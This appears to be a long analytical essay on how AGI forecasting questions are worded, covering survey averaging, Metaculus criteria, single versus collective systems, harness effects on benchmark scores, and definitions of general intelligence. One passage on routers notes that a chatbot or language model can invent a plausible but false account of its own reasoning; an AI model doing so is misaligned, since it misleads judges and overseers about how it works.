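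The method of averaging the answers matters much more. Suppose five researchers give chances of 0%, 0%, 2%, 40% and 90% that FAOL will arrive by 2060. The mean is 26%, but the median is 2%. For 2200 they give 5%, 90%, 98%, 100% and 100%, which has a mean of 79% and a median of 98%. The median starts below the mean and later rises above it. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations.

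For FAOL, the mean can also describe a view that few people hold. Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who put the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near 0%, and another who put it near 100%, so the average falls between them. The date of 2116 is also an extrapolation for half of this group, because the fixed-years question covered no year after 2073.

### Adamczewski's alternative headline

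Adamczewski's reanalysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. It pools the answers, giving each wording equal weight, and then takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

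The FAOL date of 2110 is Adamczewski's recalculation, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority gave extremely late dates. How extreme those answers are has little effect on the median, so its narrower range doesn't mean that researchers are more certain.

From this one survey, a journalist could accurately report either that researchers see a 50% chance of machines doing everything by 2047 or that they see a 20% chance by 2048. Adamczewski recommends giving the years by which the forecast probability reaches 20% and 80%, instead of a single median year, and showing how much researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 1% to 60%.

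A practical reason for pooling is that a single date would prevent people from choosing whichever version they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, without mentioning that another wording had produced a date 69 years later, and one gave both.

However, the equal weights are arbitrary. The FAOL answers deserve more weight if thinking about hard jobs made people more careful, and less if it only made them focus on one unusual job. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The pooled date of 2073 combines answers from two groups that differed for unknown reasons, so publishing it alongside the separate dates is safer than publishing it in their place.

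### What a question writer can do

A new survey could find out which part of the wording matters by randomly and independently varying whether people see "task" or "occupation", whether they first consider specific jobs, and whether they must assume that science continues undisrupted. That makes eight versions, each with about 311 answers if the survey collected as many as the 2,488 that AI Impacts collected on HLMI and FAOL in 2023. If the late dates appeared whenever people considered specific jobs first, whether they saw "task" or "occupation", the question order would be responsible.

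Asking the same person linked questions also helps. AI Impacts asked each respondent about HLMI or FAOL but not both, so no one had to reconcile the two. Someone who answers both should give FAOL at least as high a chance as HLMI by any given year, and should not give any occupation a later date than FAOL. The survey program could flag contradictions and let the person revise either answer. The question writer should also keep the original answers, since people may just change whichever number is easier to change.

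AI Impacts already makes a simpler check within each question. In 2023, it discarded 555 answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, because the probability that something has happened by a given year can't fall as the year gets later. The 2022 questionnaire also had an optional comment box for how people had interpreted the questions. Requiring a random tenth of respondents to fill it in would show whether they take "occupation" to include licenses and employers.

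Someone writing a question for a forecasting website can post two versions and see whether the forecasts differ. A forecaster can run a similar test alone by writing down the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance, waiting a week, and then estimating the probability of AGI by that year without looking at her first answer. If she writes 30%, she shouldn't put much trust in either answer.

Whoever publishes a forecast should include the full wording of the question, because the same label can have different definitions. Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI for their 2019 survey, and AI Impacts warns that much of their data isn't directly comparable with its own. The full wording also lets readers find mistakes. AI Impacts meant to ask about HLMI within 50 years, but a typo in 2016 made it 40, and it kept the mistake in later surveys so that the results would stay comparable.

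A well-worded question can still produce a misleading forecast if the report describes the question differently. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what share of its panelists would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, but had reported the answers as the chances of those scenarios. A forecaster who expects 23% of a panel to choose the fastest scenario may think that scenario has almost no chance. The institute later changed its report to match the question.

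A report of a forecast should give the survey's date as well as the question's wording. "Within 20 years" meant 2042 to people surveyed in the summer of 2022 and 2043 to those surveyed in October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier even though its definition hadn't changed.

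## Requiring one system or allowing many

A question's wording also determines whether one machine must do everything or several specialist systems can share the work. Existing definitions range from clearly allowing a collection of specialists to clearly excluding it. Max Roser, founder of the website Our World in Data, defines human-level AI in terms of "a machine, or a network of machines". Two popular questions on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people publish forecasts, clearly exclude such a collection.

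| Wording | Who uses it | Would a collection of specialists count? |
|---|---|---|
| "Unaided machines" | AI Impacts | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Machines "collectively" | Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
| "A machine, or a network of machines" | Max Roser | Yes, if the machines are connected |
| "A commercially available AI system" | The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel | Unclear |
| "A single unified software system" | Two Metaculus questions | No |

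"Unaided" excludes help from people, not from other machines. The word might still exclude a collection of specialist systems if a person had to assign each job to a specialist. Employers pay dispatchers and managers to do this, so machines would have to do it too before they could do "every task".

Zhang and colleagues explicitly allowed for many systems by asking when machines will be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" that matter economically. We can't tell from their survey how much the word "collectively" changed the forecast, because their definition also differed from AI Impacts' in other ways.

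The panel's wording is the hardest to apply. Software companies often sell many programs under one name and one subscription. If a company sold forty specialist programs that way, some panelists might call the package "an AI system" and others might not.

### How much later one system arrives

Requiring one system to meet every criterion can delay the event but can't bring it forward. Suppose one company's language model can pass a conversation test in 2026 but can't assemble a model car until 2031. Another company's robot can assemble the car in 2028 but can't pass the conversation test until 2033. The event happens in 2028 if a collection counts, and in 2031 if one system has to meet both criteria.

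In general, let t(s, c) be the date when system s first meets criterion c. Then

date for a collection = the latest, over all criteria, of the earliest t(s, c) for any system;

date for one system = the earliest, over all systems, of the latest t(s, c) for any criterion.

The date for a collection is never later than the date for one system, and the two are equal if the same system is first to meet every criterion. Forecasters who expect one general model to lead at everything can therefore give nearly the same date under either wording, while those who expect the best robots and the best language models to come from different companies should give a later date for one system.

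### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020, and Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* followed in August. Each question has four criteria. The weaker set should be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the stronger set only has to be possible for some people. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the stronger criteria as they stood in March 2026.

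| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a typed conversation, well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass for human for two hours, with text, images and audio, while the judges try hard to expose it |
| Knowledge | Beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
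| Reasoning | Score 90% on sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |

Both questions require one integrated, or "unified", system. Such a system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress and identify objects while playing the game or building the car. The stated purpose of this requirement is to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not to add a test of self-knowledge.

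The clause makes such a short list useful. Without it, a team could meet the weaker criteria with four unrelated programs, and nobody could infer anything about a fifth task. If one system does all four without special preparation, it can probably do many other things too. A "collectively" question doesn't allow this inference, so it has to cover nearly everything people do, which makes it much harder to judge.

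Forecasters have found a weakness in the clause. A developer could train one language model specifically on the four tasks. The same network would do all of them, so no one could object that it was made of separate parts, but it might be poor at everything else. Defenders reply that the clause also requires "a single system applicable to many problems", which such a model wouldn't be. A question writer could settle this by banning special training for the listed tasks, or by letting the judge add a fifth task at the time of testing.

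Neither question had resolved when Metaculus listed its latest forecasts in the second half of 2026. The median date for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, with the middle 50% of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The median for general AI was November 8, 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The table compares these medians with earlier ones from The Decoder, Anthony's question page and Metaculus.

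| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

AI improved enormously between 2023 and mid-2026, yet the forecast date for the weaker question moved two years further into the future. The question's peculiar criteria may partly explain this, since no company has much reason to prepare its best model for a video game from 1984. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money betting market based on the question, one bettor staked 500 units on "no", citing the game and the "unified system" requirement.

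The clause can affect other forecasts too. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast is 28. If a judge accepted a collection of specialists as weak AGI, the count would start sooner, so the answer would probably be larger even if the arrival date of superintelligence stayed the same.

### Whether a router could pass

A router reads each request and sends it to one of several systems. Suppose an engineer uses one to connect a chatbot, an exam solver and a program that plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. During a game, a judge asks how it is going and what the object on the left is. The router sends the question to the chatbot, which hasn't seen the game and can only guess, so the collection fails.

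The engineer can fix this by giving the chatbot the current screen and a record of the moves. The chatbot can then identify the objects and report progress correctly, as the clause suggests a unified system could. If the judge asks why the player jumped over a skull instead of waiting, the chatbot can invent a reason that fits the record, and the judge would have trouble catching it. A single language model can also give a false account of its own reasoning. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the system is unified.

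The collection still violates the ban on cobbled-together parts, but a judge can't apply that ban without knowing how the system works inside, which companies often keep secret.

A more demanding test would require the system to use information from one task in another. The judge could tell it in plain English to cross the next room without touching the rope, then ask what made that harder. The chatbot could interpret the instruction, but a game-playing program trained only on screens and scores couldn't follow it. The engineer would need a component that turned new instructions into new ways of playing. If a collection had such a component for every pair of tasks, it would be very hard to tell from its behavior that it wasn't one system. The researcher K. Eric Drexler goes further and argues that a broad enough set of AI services could provide general abilities without any single general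 agent.

### Cases that the clause leaves open

Most AI products fall between a single bare model and a collection of unrelated programs, so a question writer has to decide in advance how to treat them.

A language model that uses a calculator still seems like one system, just as an accountant with a calculator is still one person. It's less clear when the tool does the difficult part. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, through controls that ranged from commands to individual motors to high-level instructions. A model that commands the motors itself has the skill of walking, but if it only sends "walk forward" to a controller that engineers built for walking, much of the skill belongs to the controller. The Metaculus question about general AI lets the system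 have "appropriate actuators", meaning the motors and grippers, but a judge would also need to know whose software moves them.

A model can write some of its own tools. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which makes a series of AI tests, describes a setup in which the model could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. These are specialist programs, but the general system made them when it needed them, so they are evidence of its breadth. A reasonable rule would allow tools that the system makes during the test and ordinary tools such as a web browser, but exclude tools that people built for the tested tasks.

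When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. Both could attempt almost any request, so the router mainly saved time and money. The clause bans parts "specialized to tasks like the above", which doesn't describe these models. Separate law and chemistry models behind a router would fit that description much better. A judge could check by giving every task to the same model. If the results barely change, the router isn't the source of the system's breadth.

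A company might start with one general model and fine-tune a separate version for each of forty jobs. Each version has different weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the bookkeeping version may have become worse at translation. If staff choose which version to load, this is a collection of specialists. If the system recognizes the job and loads the right version itself, it is closer to a router with specialists behind it. Either way, the company had to prepare for each job beforehand, so a new job would probably expose the difference from a single general system. The simplest rule is to fix the weights before anyone announces the tasks.

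**Thousands of copies of one model.** A system can have many parts without being a collection of specialists, as with the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. If every copy has the same weights and could do any other copy's work, there is little reason for the clause to exclude them. But a result from 10,000 copies doesn't show what one copy can do, and comparing it with one person's work is misleading. A question about "one system" should therefore specify how many copies may work together or limit their total cost.

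A company may have one model that writes proofs, another that makes videos and a third that drives cars. Together they may do a great deal, but people can easily credit it all to the best-known model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from September, when prominent executives were suggesting that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. OpenAI had just announced its Navier–Stokes result, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only helped formalize and check it. The society therefore warns against counting abilities shown by several systems as Astra's. If a question lets systems qualify "collectively", both models' work would count.

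### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Even when only one model is involved, a judge has to decide what belongs to the system, including whether to count the harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The harness can make a large difference to results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

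ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other, an adapter for OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the model's context window. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

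Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter adds 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. A forecasting question about whether Astra could score 90% would resolve as "no" at every setting in the standard harness and "yes" at every setting with the adapter. Extra spending doesn't explain the difference, since the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000 and the one that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000.

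OpenAI had already argued that the official harness was unfair to its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history grew too long, the model also lost the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it points out that its ordinary products use these settings, and human players also remember their plans between moves.

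ARC Prize also has good reasons to keep the standard harness. It lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the model has access to all the information it needs to solve each game. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with this harness by deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize also can't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it can't check what the model carries forward. It now publishes both scores.

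The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the same model got both scores, but its title overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no puzzle-solving program. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, and although it played a different set of games, that gap is too large to attribute to the harness. The result is better described as the performance of a model that can remember its own reasoning.

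A unified-system clause wouldn't determine which of these scores counts, because neither harness adds a specialist system. A question that uses such a test also needs a line that either names the harness or allows the system whatever memory and tools its ordinary customers get.

### Matching the wording to the purpose

Letting systems qualify collectively suits a question about wages or unemployment, since specialist systems can replace workers too. Requiring one system could date the event years after most of the job losses. A suitable wording would be "machines, working separately or together, can do the work, including deciding which machine does what". A limit on the total cost would also help, since forty specialist systems might need forty contracts and a lot of work to connect.

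The same applies to questions about how fast AI research will go. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The test is how much research the company gets done, whether by one model or a hundred.

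The unified-system clause is necessary when someone wants to know what a particular system can do. A buyer who sees a model succeed at ten tasks may want to know whether to trust it with an eleventh, and a safety tester may need to know whether one model can both plan a cyberattack and carry it out. Evidence from ten separate models wouldn't help either of them. A question for this purpose could require "one system, with the same weights, tools and harness for every task, which nobody alters after the judge announces the tasks".

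Someone interested in both a collection of specialist systems and a single general system can ask two questions that differ only in whether one system must do all the work. Rosa might forecast 2029 for the collection and 2030 for the single system, while Tomas forecasts 2029 and 2045. They agree about when machines will be able to do the work but disagree about when one system will be able to do all of it.

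## Whether a collection of specialists is generally intelligent

Suppose the collection that Rosa and Tomas both expect in 2029 arrives on time. It has forty specialist systems behind a router, and together they do almost everything people do for pay. Someone may want to know whether the collection is generally intelligent, whether or not it counts under a question's wording, because that affects what happens when a customer asks for something none of the systems was built to do.

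People who argue about whether a collection of specialists is generally intelligent often have different collections in mind. Some imagine a fixed set of programs, while others include whatever makes the programs, so that the collection can add new skills to itself. Most of the arguments against counting collections apply only to a fixed set.

### A town of specialists

The simplest argument for counting a collection of specialists as generally intelligent is that human economies are collections of specialists too. A town's residents can together remove an appendix, rewire a house and audit a bank, although no resident can do all three. If the residents as a group have general abilities, it seems inconsistent to deny that a collection of machines that does the same work has them.

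Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, make a similar comparison with research institutions, which can solve problems that span too many fields for any one scholar. They also draw on philosophers who think a corporation can be an agent with aims that differ from its members'. Even François Chollet, whose measure of intelligence is the basis of the best argument against fixed collections, accepts part of this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he writes that markets, companies and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, because they adapt and achieve goals in many settings. He thinks people don't call them intelligent because they aren't human-like enough.

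But the residents of a town can learn. When electric lighting replaced gas, lamplighters could take up other trades and apprentices could train as electricians. If everyone had been permanently stuck in one trade, the town would have had no electricians. The comparison with a town shows that specialists can do more together than any of them can alone, but not that specialists who never learn could keep up with new demands. Anyone who argues that a collection of specialists is generally intelligent therefore has to explain where new skills would come from.

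### Drexler's service that builds services

The most developed explanation is Comprehensive AI Services, which Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. For example, a system might translate a letter for a person, or recognize pedestrians for the program that steers a car.

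1. AI development is a set of tasks, such as designing a network, preparing training data, testing the result and dealing with customers' complaints. None of these tasks requires someone who can do everything.
2. People do these tasks today. If AI can eventually automate all human tasks, it can automate these as well.
3. Automating some of them speeds up work on the rest, so AI development can accelerate without any one system rewriting itself.
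4. Automated AI development is itself a service. A client describes a need, and the service delivers a new system that meets it.
5. A collection that includes this service can therefore respond to any new demand by building a specialist for it. The whole is general even if none of its parts are.

For example, a port might want a system that spots damaged shipping containers. One service would find out from the port what counts as damage and where its cameras are. Others would suggest a design, collect pictures, train a model, test it and correct it when dockworkers report problems. The finished system could only inspect containers. Drexler similarly argues that there is little reason to give a translation program the ability to develop AI.

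Drexler thinks the usual idea of intelligence mixes up learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The two abilities usually go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a version that stays the same until the next update. On this view, general intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. It belongs to what Drexler calls "a pool of functionality" rather than to any single agent, so each specialist does not need to be able to learn.

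The separation also has practical advantages. A human driver learns mostly from their own trips, whereas a company with a fleet of self-driving cars can combine millions of miles of experience a day, train a better driving system centrally, and send it to every car.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. Its premise is that AI can automate every human task, which would include AI research. Someone who thinks machines will never have certain kinds of new ideas can reject that premise. Drexler's examples from 2017 were also modest, such as programs that searched for better network designs, and he expected people to keep deciding for some time what those programs should search through. But anyone who expects a collection of specialists to do "every task" has accepted the premise, and can't consistently exclude the task of making new specialists.

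### A general system that nobody designed

Drexler describes a way to organize AI development, but Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think something similar could arise without anyone planning it. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability first appears in a network of AI agents that have different skills and hand work to one another, though no single agent is an AGI.

One example is a financial report that four agents produce together and that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and Agent D writes code to analyze the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

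They expect such networks mainly because of cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialized agents and for software that picks the right one for each job. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents from different companies to find and use each other. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. General ability could also arrive suddenly, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning work to existing agents.

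The financial report example only weakly supports the hypothesis, because one model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do the same job. It would be more convincing if each agent had an ability that was hard to add to the others.

It would also be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI had arrived, since there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. This measures cooperation as well as breadth. Rosa and Tomas's forty specialists could do nearly all paid work and still fail the test if each job needed only one of them. The test would therefore be useful for finding out whether the specialists can do more together than separately, but misleading as a guide to their effect on jobs.

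### Skills that developers can buy

Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill because a developer can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data. A system can gain skill in either way without being able to cope with anything new.

He illustrates this with a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game only by looking for the nearest match.

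OpenAI Five is an example of skill that came from a huge amount of training. It beat top human players at the video game *Dota 2* after training on 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things instead. A chess program may contain only what its engineers learned. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

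He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the measure is roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution has to go beyond what the system started with and what would have been enough in training. Priors are the share of the solution that the system started with. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning, and the total keeps growing if the system needs the same lesson many times. The full formula averages over all the ways training might go, counting failures as zero, and then over all the tasks in a chosen range.

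Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game. The generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, and both start with priors of 0.1. The fast learner needs experience of 0.4, so difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience is 0.5/0.5, or 1. The slow learner needs experience of 2.4, so its fraction is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The fast learner is therefore five times as intelligent on this task, even though both play equally well.

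A fixed collection of specialists scores close to zero on this measure. It already contains the solutions to the forty jobs its developers prepared it for, so those jobs involve almost no generalization difficulty, and it never reaches the required skill at other jobs. Adding a forty-first specialist would make the collection more useful but would not raise its score.

This result is hard to accept if intelligence includes what a system can already do. Drexler asks us to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. The scientist can't acquire lasting new skills, but most people would still call them intelligent. Chollet could reply that solving an unfamiliar problem in an afternoon also involves adapting to something new. A fixed specialist might do that within its own field, so the example only slightly supports counting a collection of specialists as generally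 intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. The tests based on it, which began with the puzzles in his 2019 paper and led to ARC-AGI-3, don't fully capture it either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

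### Block's lookup table

Right answers may not be enough to show that a system is intelligent. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. The table contains a sensible reply to anything the other person might type. The machine could pass for human, but it does no thinking, and any intelligence behind its replies belongs to whoever wrote the table.

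Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter respond that it doesn't matter how the machine works. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they argue that a machine that really can succeed in a huge range of situations has an amazing ability to solve problems, even if it does so with an absurdly large lookup table. They also argue that the definition shouldn't include efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

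In practice, though, no one could build the table. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text so well that each additional character carries only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. A judge who types 500 characters, about the length of a short paragraph, could therefore send roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ sensible messages, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that handles a long and unrestricted conversation must use a method that needs less storage than a table of prepared replies.

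A short or predictable test is different, because developers can prepare for it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a computer that contains separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a bundle of programs written for IQ questions, which is safe for people but not for computers.

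A collection of specialists falls between this computer and Block's table. Its translator can handle sentences nobody has written before, so it isn't just repeating stored answers. But its developers chose the fields in advance, much as the table's programmers chose its replies. Right answers are good evidence of general intelligence only if the questions come from outside the fields the developers prepared for.

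### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's own definition counts only results, but it counts them in every situation a computer could simulate. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
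- μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job, which responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
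- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit halves it, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added up, and Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favor simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the largest weights.

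The formula ranks Deep Blue, the chess computer, below a very basic learner. The learner keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed. It usually repeats whatever has worked best, but 10% of the time it tries something random. It would be very bad at chess, but it can learn easy patterns in a great many environments. Deep Blue excels in one complex environment, which the formula gives a tiny weight, and fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere.

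The formula doesn't require π to be a single program. A router and forty specialists count as one agent if together they receive observations and return actions. A fixed collection would score low because it can't handle most environments, not because it has many parts.

Nobody can calculate the exact score because no program can work out the shortest description of every environment, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. The paper suggests a substitute that favors environments a computer can simulate quickly. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure complexity, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents. The weights also aren't based on what people need. Nursing would count for almost nothing because it is a very complex environment. The formula helps explain what generality means,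 but it would make a poor forecasting question about jobs.

### A router meets a fourth game

A small example of the formula shows how a fixed collection of specialists can look general until it faces something new. Suppose there are three games, each with a complexity of 3 bits and therefore a weight of 1/8. Each game lasts 100 rounds, and winning a round earns a reward of 0.01.

One competitor is a router with three specialists, one for each game. The other is a general learner that has already practiced all three. Both win 90 rounds of every game, so each scores 3 × 0.90 × 1/8, or 0.3375. A judge who saw only these results couldn't tell the two apart.

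The judge adds a fourth game with the same weight. The router sends it to the specialist for the most similar game, which wins one round in ten by luck and scores 0.10. The learner also wins one round in ten at first, but after 25 rounds it has learned the game and wins nine in ten, so it scores 0.70. The totals are now 0.35 for the router and 0.425 for the learner.

The gap is small because three of the four games were familiar. If there were 100 equally weighted games and only three were familiar, the router would average about 0.12 per game and the learner about 0.71. The result therefore depends on how much of the test is new. An employer would have a very good reason to prefer the learner if the work changed every month, but no reason if there were only three stable jobs to fill.

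### Whether people are general either

Some researchers reject the debate because they think not even people are generally intelligent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. He loses to ordinary chess software, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess.

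Chollet gives more examples of human limits. People can find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map almost immediately, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can fit flat shapes together easily and solid shapes with more difficulty, but they can't do it with four-dimensional shapes. Legg and Hutter also suspected that people might not score especially high on their formula, because so much of the brain processes input from the human senses.

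Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one of the eight possible sequences and by 1 in another, so whatever rule the program uses, it will be right for exactly four of the eight.

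The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, but real problems aren't spread evenly like that. If most sequences in the world repeat themselves, as 000 and 111 do, then "predict the same digit again" is a much better rule than its opposite. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because the formula gives simple environments more weight. Chollet similarly notes that the problems that matter in our universe are not an even sample of all conceivable ones. The theorem also doesn't help us choose between a general learner and a collection of specialists, because averaged over all possible problems, both would do no better than guessing.

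A more relevant argument is that resources are limited. A system that has to be good at many unrelated tasks must divide its capacity among them, and training on one can make it worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at each. But they acknowledge that learning one task can also help with another when the two have something in common. Comparisons between real systems are therefore better evidence than the general argument. A learner also doesn't have to master every task in advance, because it can put its effort into the ones that come up.

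In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. As Goldfeder and colleagues report the exchange, Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

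Both sides have a point, but they use "general" to mean different things. Hassabis is right that failing at four-dimensional puzzles doesn't make people narrow in the way Deep Blue is narrow. People invented chess, learned to play it and built the machines that beat them at it. But being able to learn anything eventually is a weak standard. Legg and Hutter observe that a system might eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of possible answers, which takes little intelligence. A crude search program with unlimited time could meet Hassabis's standard as he describes it, so any standard that separates people from such a program must include speed.

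Goldfeder and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. They recommend building specialists and combining them where necessary, but a fixed collection of specialists would get no credit under their measure.

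Their position also blurs the line between one system and many. Some large models send each piece of input to a small part of the network that has become specialized in handling it. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as specialization inside an apparently general system, and describe the brain as a "system of systems". If a model or a person can be general while relying on specialized parts, it's hard to see why a collection of separate specialist systems couldn't be.

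The dispute over whether people deserve the word "general" matters very little to a forecaster, because a question about the work people do can use the same list of tasks either way. But the dispute does limit what critics can reasonably demand of a collection of specialists. Since people can't learn absolutely anything, critics can only require the collection to learn what people can learn, about as fast.

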